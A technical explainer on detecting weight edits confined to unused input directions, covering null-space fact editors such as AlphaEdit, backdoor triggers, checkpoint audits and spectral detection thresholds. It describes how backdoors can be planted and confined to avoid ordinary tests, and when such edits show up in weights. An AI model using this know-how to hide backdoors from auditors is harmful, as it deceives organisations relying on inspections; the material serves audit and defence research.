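# Can inspecting a model's weights reveal edits confined to directions that normal inputs do not use?

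## Weight matrices, unused directions and what an inspector can see

A neural network turns inputs into outputs through a long series of simple calculations that depend on millions or billions of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and the developer saves them to a file called a checkpoint. Anyone who has the file can run the model, train it further on new data (fine-tune it) or change the weights directly. Many organisations run checkpoints that someone else produced, so they have reason to ask whether a file contains anything its publisher did not disclose.

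The activity that ordinary inputs produce in a model rarely uses every direction to which a weight matrix can respond. A change that acts only on the unused directions leaves ordinary behaviour as it was, so it is hard to detect by testing. Whether an inspector can find it by reading the weights depends on some linear algebra and on what the inspector has besides the weights file.

### A layer as a memory

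A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At several points in each layer the model multiplies a vector by a weight matrix:

y = Wk

Here k is the activation that enters the matrix W, and y is the output. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, treat such a matrix as a memory. The vector k is a key that encodes a subject, such as a basketball player's name, and y is the value stored under it, such as the sport he plays. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) connects this idea to Teuvo Kohonen's correlation matrix memories of 1972, in which the matrix is the storage and multiplying it by a key reads out a value.

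Suppose an inspector runs the model on clean inputs, meaning ordinary text with nothing special hidden in it, and records every activation that enters W. Side by side as columns, these activations form a matrix K₀. It gains a column with every token, so it soon becomes too large to handle, and people work with a summary instead:

C = K₀K₀ᵀ

If activations have d entries, C is a d × d matrix no matter how much text the inspector uses. It is proportional to the uncentred covariance of the activations. Meng and colleagues estimate it from a sample of inputs because nobody outside the original training run knows the full set of keys.

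C has the same null space as K₀ᵀ. For any unit vector v, vᵀCv is the sum of the clean activations' squared components along v. If that sum is zero, every component is zero, so no clean activation points even partly along v. *EvoEdit* (2025), a paper on editing facts in language models, uses this shared null space to find the unused directions without storing K₀.

Any weight matrix splits into independent channels. Each channel takes one input direction, multiplies it by a strength and sends the result along one output direction. The strengths are called singular values, and the number of nonzero ones is the matrix's rank. The input directions with nonzero strength span the row space. Inputs at right angles to the row space produce zero output and make up the null space.

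The phrase "null space" can be confusing because W and C have different null spaces. The null space of W contains the inputs that W maps to zero. The null space of C is the unused input subspace, the directions that clean activations do not occupy, which W may map to large outputs. A null-space edit is a change to W that acts only on the unused input subspace.

### An example in three dimensions

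Take a matrix with three inputs and two outputs, and three clean activations: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 0). They fill the first two axes and never touch the third. Multiplying out K₀K₀ᵀ gives a C with rows (5, 2, 0), (2, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Its singular values are 6, 1 and 0, and the zero belongs to the third axis. Now someone adds 3 to a single entry of W, in the column that reads that axis:

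```
W = [ 2 0 1 ]    ΔW = [ 0 0 3 ]    W + ΔW = [ 2 0 4 ]
    [ 0 1 0 ]         [ 0 0 0 ]             [ 0 1 0 ]
```

| Activation | Output before the edit | Output after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), clean | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (0, 1, 0), clean | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (2, 1, 0), clean | (4, 1) | (4, 1) |
| (1, 0, 1), special | (3, 0) | (6, 0) |

Every clean output is exactly the same, because ΔW acts only on the third entry of the activation, and that entry is zero. In general, an edit preserves clean outputs if ΔWK₀ = 0, since then (W + ΔW)K₀ = WK₀. AlphaEdit, a method for correcting facts in language models, relies on this property to avoid changing other facts.

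The matrix has still changed. Its larger singular value rises from √5, about 2.24, to √20, about 4.47, while the smaller one stays at 1 and the rank stays at 2. Anyone with both versions can subtract them and find the added 3, but someone with only the edited version sees just a 4 in one corner. The original already had a 1 there, so a response to an unused direction does not alone prove an edit.

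*The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023), a theoretical paper on networks that learn one task after another, points out that the null space common to all earlier data may be empty. In practice, the unused subspace therefore includes directions in which clean activations have almost no component, and *EvoEdit* likewise refers to an approximate null space. An edit confined to this subspace can still change the outputs for clean inputs, an effect called leakage. For example, if a fourth clean activation were (1, 0, 0.1), the edit would change its first output from 2.1 to 2.4.

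### Backdoors and checkpoint audits

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. Khilar (2026) builds a small, harmless example in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. The models learn to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. Some of them also learn to agree with the wrong answer whenever the question opens with a set phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". A backdoored model answers about 88% of test questions correctly without the phrase, the same as before, but follows the wrong suggestion nearly every time when the phrase is present.

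Accuracy tests are a poor way to detect such behaviour. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, explains that standard performance metrics usually expose attacks that degrade a model on all inputs, but a backdoor affects only a small set of targeted inputs.

A null-space edit is not necessarily a backdoor, since an engineer can also use unused directions to update an outdated fact. Attackers can plant backdoors without null-space edits, through ordinary training on poisoned examples, without trying to confine the change to any subspace.

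In a checkpoint audit, an inspector examines a model's saved weights, and sometimes also runs tests on the model, to decide whether to trust it. The typical case in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is an organisation that has outsourced a model's development and must check what it receives. TrojAI was a research programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, and it used "trojan" to mean a backdoor.

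One argument for inspecting weights is that a test reveals hidden behaviour only if its input contains the trigger, while the weights that produce the behaviour are always in the file. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, makes this argument and tests it on small models whose backdoor sends web requests in generated code to a different host. A language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models when given a summary of the weight changes, and 46 when given a summary of a few test runs instead. The difference could be due to chance, but the result does not support the idea that weights are the better place to look.

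### Scores, false alarms and AUC

An inspector usually computes some number from the weights and checks whether it is unusual, which is anomaly detection. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that deviates considerably from a concept of normality. It models normality as a probability distribution, and an observation counts as anomalous when its probability density under that distribution is below a small threshold.

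For weights, the choice of normal cases can make or break the method. Khilar scores every token in the vocabulary by how strongly a fine-tune's weight change acts on it. Two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes of the same base model gave token scores that correlated at 0.78, so most of the raw score reflects the base model and has nothing to do with backdoors. Khilar therefore converts each raw score σ into

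z = (σ − μ) / s

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the same token's score across harmless fine-tunes. Without this step the method recovered no triggers.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless models that a detector flags. In Bulut's main test, it was 7 of 320, or 2.2%. Lowering the detector's threshold catches more backdoored models but also flags more harmless ones, so neither the false-positive rate nor the detection rate means much without the other.

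AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, summarizes the trade-off between them in one number. It is the chance that a detector scores a random backdoored model above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three backdoored models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The backdoored model scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. A threshold of 0.5 would still miss one backdoored model and flag one harmless one.

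*Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, a review of medical testing, notes that the AUC does not depend on a specific operating point. TrojAI switched to the AUC for much the same reason. Its first metric gave poor scores to detectors whose probabilities were poorly calibrated, even when their yes-or-no verdicts were often right. An inspector who must accept or reject a single file still has to pick a threshold, and a high AUC does not provide one.

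### Three questions that audits run together

An auditor needs different kinds of evidence to determine whether anyone changed a matrix, where in the input space the change acts, and whether the change is malicious.

An inspector can tell whether a matrix changed by comparing it with a trusted copy. If the publisher is trustworthy, digital signatures can show this without any linear algebra. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes signing and provenance tools as addressing important questions, but different ones from an audit of behaviour. A valid signature identifies who released a file, but the file may still contain a backdoor that the signer planted or failed to notice.

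The inspector needs clean activations to find out where a change acts. Let P be the projection onto the unused input subspace, which keeps only the part of a vector lying in unused directions. An unused-subspace test measures the share of the change that acts in this subspace, ‖ΔWP‖² / ‖ΔW‖², where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. For the three-dimensional edit, the share is 9/9, or 1. If the edit had also added 1 to the top-left entry, the share would be 9/10.

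Whether an edit is malicious depends on the intent behind it, which is not a property of the weight matrix. The reviewing model first flagged 40 of the 47 models, but with the same weights it flagged only 1 after Bulut told it that the redirect to a new host was intended. A company moving its servers to a new domain might well order exactly that change.

Reese and colleagues observe that a network that keeps misclassifying one category may contain a trojan or may just be badly trained, and that false positives were a major problem throughout the programme. Evidence that a change avoids ordinary inputs is therefore only a reason to investigate, since well-meaning editors also confine their changes this way.

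### What the inspector has to work with

An inspector who has the exact reference checkpoint, the trusted version from just before the suspected change, can compute ΔW directly. The nonzero entries of ΔW are exactly the changes made since that checkpoint.

More often the suspect is a fine-tuned model and the inspector has only its base model. ΔW then contains both the suspected change and all the changes from legitimate fine-tuning. Detectors that work from weight differences therefore compare the suspect with harmless fine-tunes of the same base. Khilar's method needs about five of these, and Bulut's uses up to 30. Reese and colleagues found detection significantly easier when all the models came from a single source model, because an inspector could probe the weight difference for odd behaviour. Models trained from separate random starts have very different weights, so subtracting one from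 another reveals little.

An inspector who has a set of models labelled as backdoored or harmless can also train a meta-classifier, a classifier that takes models as inputs. TrojAI built 19,264 models for this kind of work, roughly half of them with trojans. Few defenders could build a similar set, and TrojAI cut the training sets in later rounds to make them more realistic, sometimes to one clean and one poisoned model.

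An inspector may have only the suspect model and no reference weights. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) tested two AI auditors, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, under this condition. Each received one full checkpoint at a time and could read the weights and run the model. Bulut reports that one auditor flagged 1 of the 103 unedited checkpoints and the other flagged 2. But the auditor that flagged 1 reached no verdict on the other 102, so its low false-positive rate is of little use to someone who needs a model cleared.

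Bulut's earlier experiments show that comparison with a clean model helps reveal a backdoor. When a language model was given a backdoored and a clean fine-tune side by side, it picked out the backdoored one in 17 of 17 pairs. When it judged each model alone, it flagged 2 of 17. Choosing between two is the easier task, since a guess is right half the time, but guessing would very rarely get all 17 right.

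Khilar collects clean activations by running only the trusted base model. An inspector without a base model has to run the suspect model itself and accept any risk that carries. If the edit is perfectly confined, the suspect yields the same C as the original, because clean outputs do not change and so neither do the clean activations entering later layers.

C does not supply the missing reference. In the three-dimensional example, an inspector with the edited matrix and C can establish that the third axis is unused and that the matrix responds to it with strength 4. The inspector cannot tell from those two matrices whether training produced the 4 or someone raised it from 1.

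## How an edit is kept away from ordinary inputs

Null-space edits come from work on correcting facts in language models. Facts go out of date, and retraining a model to fix a few of them is too expensive, so engineers change a weight matrix directly. But one matrix stores many facts, and a change that corrects one easily disturbs others. Engineers can limit the disturbance by confining the change to input directions that the other facts do not use. How strictly they confine the edit, and how large it must then be, affects how much evidence an auditor might find.

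### Correcting a fact

Null-space editors for language models usually follow an approach known as locate-then-edit. They first find the layers that matter most for recalling facts, by adding noise to the model's internal activations, restoring the originals a few at a time and watching which ones bring the right answer back. They then work out which output vector v would make the model give the new answer, and change W so that the fact's activation k produces v. The output has to change by

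r = v − Wk

For several facts at once, the activations become the columns of a matrix K₁ and the desired outputs the columns of V₁. MEMIT, the editor that Meng and colleagues introduced, chooses the change Δ that minimises

‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

K₀ again holds clean activations, and V₀ = WK₀ holds their original outputs. The first term measures the error on the new facts, and the second measures how much the edit changes the original outputs.

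Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) argue in *AlphaEdit* that editors tend to favour the first term, so the damage builds up over a long series of edits. In one case, they edited GPT2-XL, a small language model, to place Lower Assam in Romania. Lower Assam is in India, but the test set, CounterFact, uses false facts so that a model cannot pass by relying on what it learned before the edit. When asked to continue a sentence about getting to Lower Assam, the model edited with MEMIT produced fragments about seas and the Mediterranean, while the model edited with AlphaEdit wrote fluent sentences about Romania.

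### Building the projector

AlphaEdit drops the second term and tries to make the damage zero by construction. Fang and colleagues build K₀ from 100,000 random Wikipedia facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object. They compute C = K₀K₀ᵀ and find its eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions of length 1. Each eigenvector u has an eigenvalue, uᵀCu, and an eigenvalue of zero means that the direction is unused.

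The next step is to keep only the eigenvectors with zero eigenvalues and place them side by side as the columns of a matrix Û. The projector is

P = ÛÛᵀ

This is the same projection that the unused-subspace test uses. AlphaEdit then replaces the change Δ with ΔP, so P projects each activation before Δ acts on it.

The proof that this protects clean outputs is short. Clean activations have no component along the columns of Û, so ÛᵀK₀ = 0. It follows that

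ΔPK₀ = ΔÛ(ÛᵀK₀) = 0

so clean outputs stay the same, whatever Δ is. In the three-dimensional example, only the third axis has a zero eigenvalue, so P deletes the first two columns of any Δ and leaves the third alone.

With clean activations taken care of, AlphaEdit minimises

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖² + λ‖ΔP‖²

The second term preserves the facts that earlier edits introduced, whose activations are in Kₚ. The third is a regulariser that penalises large changes, and Fang and colleagues set its weight λ to 1. P does not depend on which facts are being edited, so the same projector can be reused for all later edits.

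Sugawara and Okada (2026), in *FedAlphaEdit*, prove that the resulting update always has the form DP for some matrix D, so it lies entirely in the estimated unused subspace. After 5,000 edits to GPT-2 XL, they found only about 0.0003% of the update's norm outside that subspace, which is zero to within the precision of their measurement. The update also contains information about the edited facts. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) proves that anyone with ΔW and P can recover the subspace that the projected activations span.

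Fang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit with 2,000 CounterFact edits to the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3, in batches of 100. The edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. Specificity, the share of questions about related but unedited subjects for which the true answer remains more probable than the new one, fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and 51.6% with MEMIT. The proof covers only activations in K₀, and related subjects may produce activations that resemble the edited ones more than anything in K₀.

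The same algebra works whatever the edit is for. *X-Edit* (2026) uses the same projection to edit medical image models, with activations from a set of anchor images instead of Wikipedia facts. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (Yin, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can also confine a backdoor this way, preserving the model's safety and general usefulness when the trigger is absent.

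### The price of confinement

A null-space edit acts only on the part of an activation that lies in the unused subspace. If that part is small, the edit has to be large.

To see how large, suppose an editor wants to change the output for one activation k by r, so that ΔWk = r. The norm ‖ΔW‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and a matrix cannot stretch a vector by more than its norm:

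‖r‖ = ‖ΔWk‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ ‖k‖

Every edit that produces the change therefore has a norm of at least ‖r‖/‖k‖, and the matrix rkᵀ/‖k‖² has exactly that norm. A null-space edit satisfies ΔW = ΔWP, so the same argument gives

‖r‖ = ‖ΔWPk‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ ‖Pk‖

The smallest null-space edit is r(Pk)ᵀ/‖Pk‖², with norm ‖r‖/‖Pk‖.

If ‖r‖ = 2, ‖k‖ = 10, and 1% of k's squared length lies in the unused subspace, then ‖Pk‖² = 1 and the smallest null-space edit has norm 2. Without the null-space constraint, the smallest edit would have norm 0.2. The table gives the result for other shares.

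| Share of k's squared length in the unused subspace | ‖Pk‖ | Norm of the smallest null-space edit | Compared with no constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 0.2 | the same |
| 25% | 5 | 0.4 | 2 times |
| 1% | 1 | 2 | 10 times |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 20 | 100 times |

If k has no component at all in the unused subspace, no null-space edit can change its output.

The edit in the three-dimensional example added 3 to one entry, which was the smallest possible confined edit. The special activation was (1, 0, 1), so Pk = (0, 0, 1), and the output had to change by 3. Without the constraint, the smallest edit would have added 1.5 to two entries in the top row, for a norm of about 2.1, but it would also have changed the first output for the clean activation (1, 0, 0) from 2 to 3.5.

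AlphaEdit's regulariser penalises large edits, so when ‖Pk‖ is small the edit falls short. For a single fact, the penalty reduces the change in the output from r to

r‖Pk‖² / (‖Pk‖² + λ)

With the penalty set to λ = 1, the null-space edit in the 1% case makes half of the intended change, while an unconstrained edit makes 99% of it.

Some editors favour little-used directions without any projector. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, derive the update of ROME, an earlier editor that changes one fact at a time. ROME minimises the disturbance ‖ΔWK₀‖² subject to ΔWk = r, and the solution is

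ΔW = r(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The inverse C⁻¹ shrinks directions that clean activations use heavily and amplifies those they seldom use. A change that leans towards little-used directions is therefore not necessarily a null-space edit, and its maker may not have meant to hide it.

### Why real null spaces are approximate

The guarantee ΔPK₀ = 0 requires directions with eigenvalues of exactly zero. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that C typically has full rank, so no eigenvalue is exactly zero and editors treat small ones as zero. Fang and colleagues keep every direction whose eigenvalue is at most 0.01, while Liu and colleagues use a cut-off of 0.02. Different cut-offs can give different "unused" subspaces for the same model and data.

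The cut-off τ limits how much an edit can change clean outputs. If C is an average over clean activations and no direction in the estimated subspace has an eigenvalue above τ, the mean squared change in those outputs is at most τ‖ΔW‖². With τ = 0.01 and the norm of 2 from the example, the bound is 0.04, so a typical clean output could change by as much as 0.2, a tenth of the intended change. Confining an edit to this subspace makes it larger, which raises the bound and can undo part of the benefit of avoiding used directions.

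A finite sample adds a different error, because legal contracts or computer code may use directions that none of the 100,000 Wikipedia facts use. Fang and colleagues tested the effect of sample size by computing K₀ from as little as a tenth of their data. On CounterFact, specificity fell from 67.9% to 56.1% for LLaMA3, from 66.4% to 58.1% for GPT2-XL and from 75.5% to 68.0% for GPT-J. The share of successful edits fell by less than four percentage points for all three models, so an editor who checked only whether the edits had succeeded would hardly notice that the projector was worse.

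The data can also change after someone has computed the projector. Verma and colleagues measured the angles between the directions that different languages use least in Llama-3.1-8B's activations. For languages structurally distant from English, such as Hindi and Urdu, these angles exceeded 75 degrees. An edit that avoids English activations could therefore affect Hindi ones. Each edit also adds a fact that later edits should preserve, and *EvoEdit* notes that K₀ gains columns as editing proceeds.

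An inspector who estimates the unused subspace faces the same errors as the editor. The calculation also takes time. In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) needed 10.8 hours on one graphics card to process 100,000 Wikipedia samples and decompose the matrices.

### Measuring the leakage

Liu and colleagues define leakage as the total change in the clean outputs:

‖(W + ΔW)K₀ − V₀‖

They applied 2,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3-8B in sequence and tracked this leakage. AlphaEdit's leakage grew as the edits accumulated and was often higher than that of MEMIT, which has no projector. This was true with and without the term that protects earlier edits.

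They then made the task harder by inserting facts one at a time instead of in batches of 100, and counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the model's first choice. After 300 edits to LLaMA3, AlphaEdit's success rate was 97.3%. After 5,000 edits, it was 0%, while MEMIT's was 87.1%. On GPT-J, AlphaEdit still succeeded on 95.9% of 5,000 edits.

BetaEdit modifies AlphaEdit by restoring the penalty on damage to clean outputs and recomputing the projector about every 1,000 edits to cover facts from earlier edits. On LLaMA3, it succeeded on 89.0% of 5,000 CounterFact edits. Removing either component reduced the success rate to zero and lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, from 59.0 to 10.0.

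In another test, on Qwen3 with the ZsRE question-answering set, removing the leakage penalty reduced success from 96.7% to zero, while removing the updated projector reduced it only to 92.7%. Leakage clearly exists and grows, and the drop to zero suggests that it damages the model. But the ablations do not show that leakage alone causes the collapse, because AlphaEdit has neither component and still reached 89.1% in the same setting.

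These experiments also involve far more edits than a hidden change might need. After 300 edits to LLaMA3 with AlphaEdit, the share of unrelated facts that the model gave as its first choice fell only from 22.3% to 19.4%. A single confined edit would presumably do much less harm, so the collapse after thousands of edits is little reason to expect that one edit would show up in ordinary tests.

Confinement can also fail after the edit is finished. Sugawara and Okada studied institutions, such as hospitals, that each edit a copy of a model and then merge the results without sharing the facts. Each institution's update was almost perfectly confined to the estimated null space, but a standard merging method multiplies each update by a different matrix, which rotated up to 14% of the merged update's norm out of that space. Specificity was 4.2 points lower than when one party made all 5,000 edits.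 Plain averaging avoids this problem because it only multiplies each update by a number, which leaves the update's directions unchanged.

### Does the projector do the work?

AlphaEdit differs from MEMIT in both its regulariser and its projector, so its better results alone do not show that the projector helps. Yang and colleagues separated the effects of the two on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using about 1,000 CounterFact edits.

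Yang and colleagues first found that, at the default cut-off, only a few dozen directions had eigenvalues large enough for AlphaEdit to exclude them. The projector P was therefore almost the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. When they switched the projector off and kept the regulariser, edit success, performance on rephrased questions and specificity barely changed over most of the range of λ they tried.

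Changing λ had a much larger effect. At 0.00001, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude as editing went on, and the model's performance collapsed. From 0.001 upwards, the updates stayed bounded. The exact value mattered little between 0.001 and 1, where the average of the three scores varied by 0.8 points on Llama, 1.6 on Qwen2.5 and 0.4 on Olmo-3. The regulariser mainly stops the updates from growing out of control.

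Yang and colleagues also lowered the cut-off so that the projector excluded more directions. Specificity improved, but edit success and performance on rephrased questions fell sharply. The formula for the smallest edit predicts this drop, because excluding more directions shrinks ‖Pk‖, which makes a regularised edit fall further short of its target.

Fang and colleagues had found that the projector had a larger effect. Adding it to MEMIT and two other editors raised their editing scores by 28% on average. The two findings are hard to reconcile fully, but they concern different methods. Yang and colleagues removed the projector from AlphaEdit, whose regulariser was already keeping the updates small.

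The matrices that AlphaEdit edits in Llama-3-8B take 14,336 inputs, so a projector that excludes only a few dozen directions is close to the identity and keeps more than 99% of the input directions. Even a completely random change would have over 99% of its squared norm in that "unused" subspace. A high share would therefore be poor evidence that an edit was deliberately confined there, and an auditor would need a stricter cut-off for the test to be informative.

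### An independent replication

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the official code and then added new tests. With 2,000 edits in batches of 100, they closely matched the published scores for edit success and specificity on all three original models.

They then continued to 10,000 edits. The table shows how often each model preferred the new answer to the old one on CounterFact.

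| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT2-XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

This measure compares only two answers, so a model that has lost all relevant knowledge would score about 50%. The values near 49% therefore mean complete failure. For Llama3-8B, they agree with the zero that Liu and colleagues found using a stricter measure. The GPT-J results are harder to explain because the edits are cumulative, yet the model apparently failed at 5,000 edits and worked again at 10,000. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether this recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation. Liu and colleagues measured 95.9% for GPT-J at 5,000 edits, which makes an artefact more likely, although their setup was different.

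Making thousands of edits also damaged abilities unrelated to the edited facts. By 10,000 edits, Llama3-8B's MMLU score had dropped from about 0.6 to 0.1, and its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, had dropped from above 0.8 to below 0.1. Its score on a test of whether it refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones fell sharply after about 5,000 edits.

The method did not transfer to every newer model. It worked on Qwen2.5-3B, where 99.8% of edits succeeded and specificity fell only from 84.0% to 80.0%. On Gemma-2, only 45.3% succeeded. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause is an extra normalisation step after the edited layer, which rescales the layer's output so that the calculated change no longer has the intended effect. Phi-3 reached only 48.9%, but it had scored near chance on the test questions before editing, so its result is weak evidence about null-space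 edits.

After 2,000 edits, the edited models produced incoherent text, even though their scores for edit success and specificity matched those in the original paper. Suresh and Hariharan traced part of the problem to the code that generates text. Replacing it brought the unedited models closer to the published results, but the edited models still wrote incoherently. The cause may be another software fault, or the edits may have damaged ordinary behaviour in a way that comparing the probabilities of two answers does not detect.

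## What confinement hides and what it leaves visible

A null-space edit must satisfy ΔWK₀ = 0, which constrains only the model's outputs on clean inputs. It does not limit the size or rank of ΔW, or its effect on the weight matrix's singular values. An inspector can measure these properties directly from the checkpoint, so an edit can pass every test on clean inputs and still leave evidence in the weights.

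To find where that evidence must be, split the original matrix into a part that acts on used directions and a part that acts on unused ones:

W = W(I − P) + WP

Here I is the identity matrix, and P again projects onto the unused input subspace. A null-space edit satisfies ΔW = ΔWP, so

(W + ΔW)(I − P) = W(I − P)

(W + ΔW)P = WP + ΔW

The edit changes no entry of the used part, so no statistic computed from that part can reveal the edit. The covariance of the clean outputs can't reveal it either, because that covariance is proportional to WCWᵀ, which the edit changes only through leakage. All the evidence is in the unused part, where the edit is added to whatever training had already left.

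An inspector may not recognise the evidence an edit leaves in the weights. Cryptographers have built some backdoors that provably cannot be found there under standard assumptions. Whether an inspector can detect an ordinary null-space edit depends on how large the edit is and on what the unused part of an unedited matrix looks like.

### Norm, rank and row space

The squared norm of the edited matrix is

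‖W + ΔW‖² = ‖W‖² + 2⟨W, ΔW⟩ + ‖ΔW‖²

where ⟨W, ΔW⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. In the three-dimensional example it rises from 6 to 6 + 6 + 9 = 21. Real matrices are much larger. Take one with 4,096 outputs and 14,336 inputs, the size that Fang and colleagues edit in LLaMA3-8B, and suppose that its entries are independent with a standard deviation of 0.02. Its norm is about 153. An edit of norm 2 that is unrelated to the existing weights raises this by less than 0.01%, which nobody would notice without the exact reference.

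A long series of edits leaves a larger trace in the weights than a single edit. Liu and colleagues tracked the norm of the cumulative change over 2,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B and found that it grew much faster when the editor ignored earlier edits. They also proved that taking earlier edits into account reduces the cumulative norm, provided the edits do not conflict. Long series also damage a model's general abilities, so a single edit is harder for an inspector to detect.

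The smallest edit for one fact has rank one, so it can change the rank of W by at most one. A large trained matrix usually has full rank already, in which case the edit cannot increase it. Researchers therefore often use the effective rank, a continuous measure found by dividing the singular values by their sum and taking the exponential of the entropy of the results. It equals the ordinary rank if all the nonzero singular values are the same, and approaches 1 if a single one dominates.

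Effective rank responds very weakly to changes in the weights. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) took the language model Qwen3-0.6B and added random noise equal in size to the changes that had turned it into a chat assistant. The effective rank of its matrices changed by only 0.5%, but its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%. A far smaller edit to one matrix will therefore not be detectable from effective rank.

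The edit changes the row space even when the rank stays the same. In the three-dimensional example, the original matrix maps the input (1, 0, −2) to zero, while the edited one maps it to (−6, 0). The edit has tilted the row space towards the third axis, but an inspector needs both matrices to measure the tilt.

### How far the singular values can move

Weyl's inequality, a standard result that Altaf also uses, limits the effect of any change on the singular values. If σᵢ is the i-th largest singular value, then

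|σᵢ(W + ΔW) − σᵢ(W)| ≤ σ₁(ΔW)

In the three-dimensional example, σ₁(ΔW) is 3, and the larger singular value rises by about 2.24. For a rank-one edit, σ₁(ΔW) equals the edit's norm, so an edit of norm 0.2 cannot move any singular value by more than 0.2. The inequality gives only an upper bound, so we can use it to show that an edit is too small to disturb the spectrum, but not that an edit must be visible.

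A second inequality describes the pattern of the movement. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, use it in this form for a change of rank r:

σᵢ₊ᵣ(W) ≤ σᵢ(W + ΔW) ≤ σᵢ₋ᵣ(W)

After a rank-one edit, each singular value stays between the original values of its two neighbours. The largest has no upper neighbour, so only it can rise above the original range, and only the smallest can fall below it. A histogram of 4,096 singular values will look the same before and after. If the spectrum reveals the edit, it will normally do so through one large value that stands apart from the rest.

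### When a low-rank change stands out

Before training, the entries of a weight matrix are independent random numbers. The singular values of such a matrix fill a continuous band, called the bulk, whose shape follows the Marchenko–Pastur law. For a d × m matrix whose entries have standard deviation s, the upper edge of the bulk is at

s(√d + √m)

One might expect any added rank-one change to push the top singular value past this edge. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi prove that it does so only if the change is strong enough. They state the result for entries with variance 1/m, and rescaling it to a standard deviation of s gives the threshold

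s(dm)^¼

This is a case of the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition, named after three mathematicians who found the same behaviour in a related problem. Below the threshold, the top singular value of a very large matrix stays at the edge of the bulk, and the matching singular vectors have no systematic relation to the change. Above it, a change of strength θ produces a separate singular value at

√((θ² + s²d)(θ² + s²m)) / θ

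For the matrix with d = 4,096, m = 14,336 and s = 0.02, the threshold is about 1.75. An inspector who knows the unused input subspace can lower this threshold. If the subspace has 1,000 dimensions, expressing WP in 1,000 perpendicular unit directions that span it gives a 4,096 × 1,000 matrix. This smaller matrix contains all of a null-space edit but much less of the noise, so its threshold is about 0.90.

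In the earlier example, where 1% of the activation's squared length lay in the unused subspace, the unconstrained edit had norm 0.2 and the null-space edit had norm 2. The table lists the formulas' predictions for each edit.

| | All 14,336 input directions | Only the 1,000 unused directions |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for a rank-one change | 1.75 | 0.90 |
| Upper edge of the bulk | 3.67 | 1.91 |
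| Top singular value with the edit of norm 0.2 | 3.67 | at most 1.91 |
| Top singular value with the null-space edit of norm 2 | 3.70 | 2.49 |
| Squared cosine between the top input direction and the null-space edit's direction | 0.17 | 0.87 |

The small unconstrained edit stays below the threshold in both columns, while the null-space edit exceeds both thresholds. Confining the edit made it easier to find by reading the model's weights, although it made the edit harder to find by testing the model. In the full matrix, the null-space edit's value of 3.70 is only just above the edge, by less than 1%. Looking only at the unused directions raises the margin to 30%, and the top singular vector then points close to the direction in which the edit acts.

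Whether a confined edit is visible depends on how much confinement increases its norm. For the same required change in output, a null-space edit crosses the restricted threshold only if less than about 5% of the activation's squared length lies in unused directions, and the full threshold only if less than about 1.3% does. If a quarter does, the edit has norm 0.4 and crosses neither. The AlphaEdit projector, which keeps more than 99% of input directions, barely raises the norm or lowers the threshold, so this kind of confinement has little effect on visibility.

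These figures are inferences from the theorem, not measurements of edited models. The theorem describes the limit of very large matrices and assumes that the change is unrelated to the noise, but an editor calculates r = v − Wk from the matrix itself. The theorem applies to each singular value of ΔW separately, so a high-rank edit can have a large total norm without producing any outlier.

### Trained weights are not noise

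More seriously, training itself creates outliers. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compares weight matrices from trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with the Marchenko–Pastur law. Query matrices, which help decide which earlier tokens the model attends to, and matrices in later layers deviate most from the law. The matrices that produce the output of the attention step stay closer to it.

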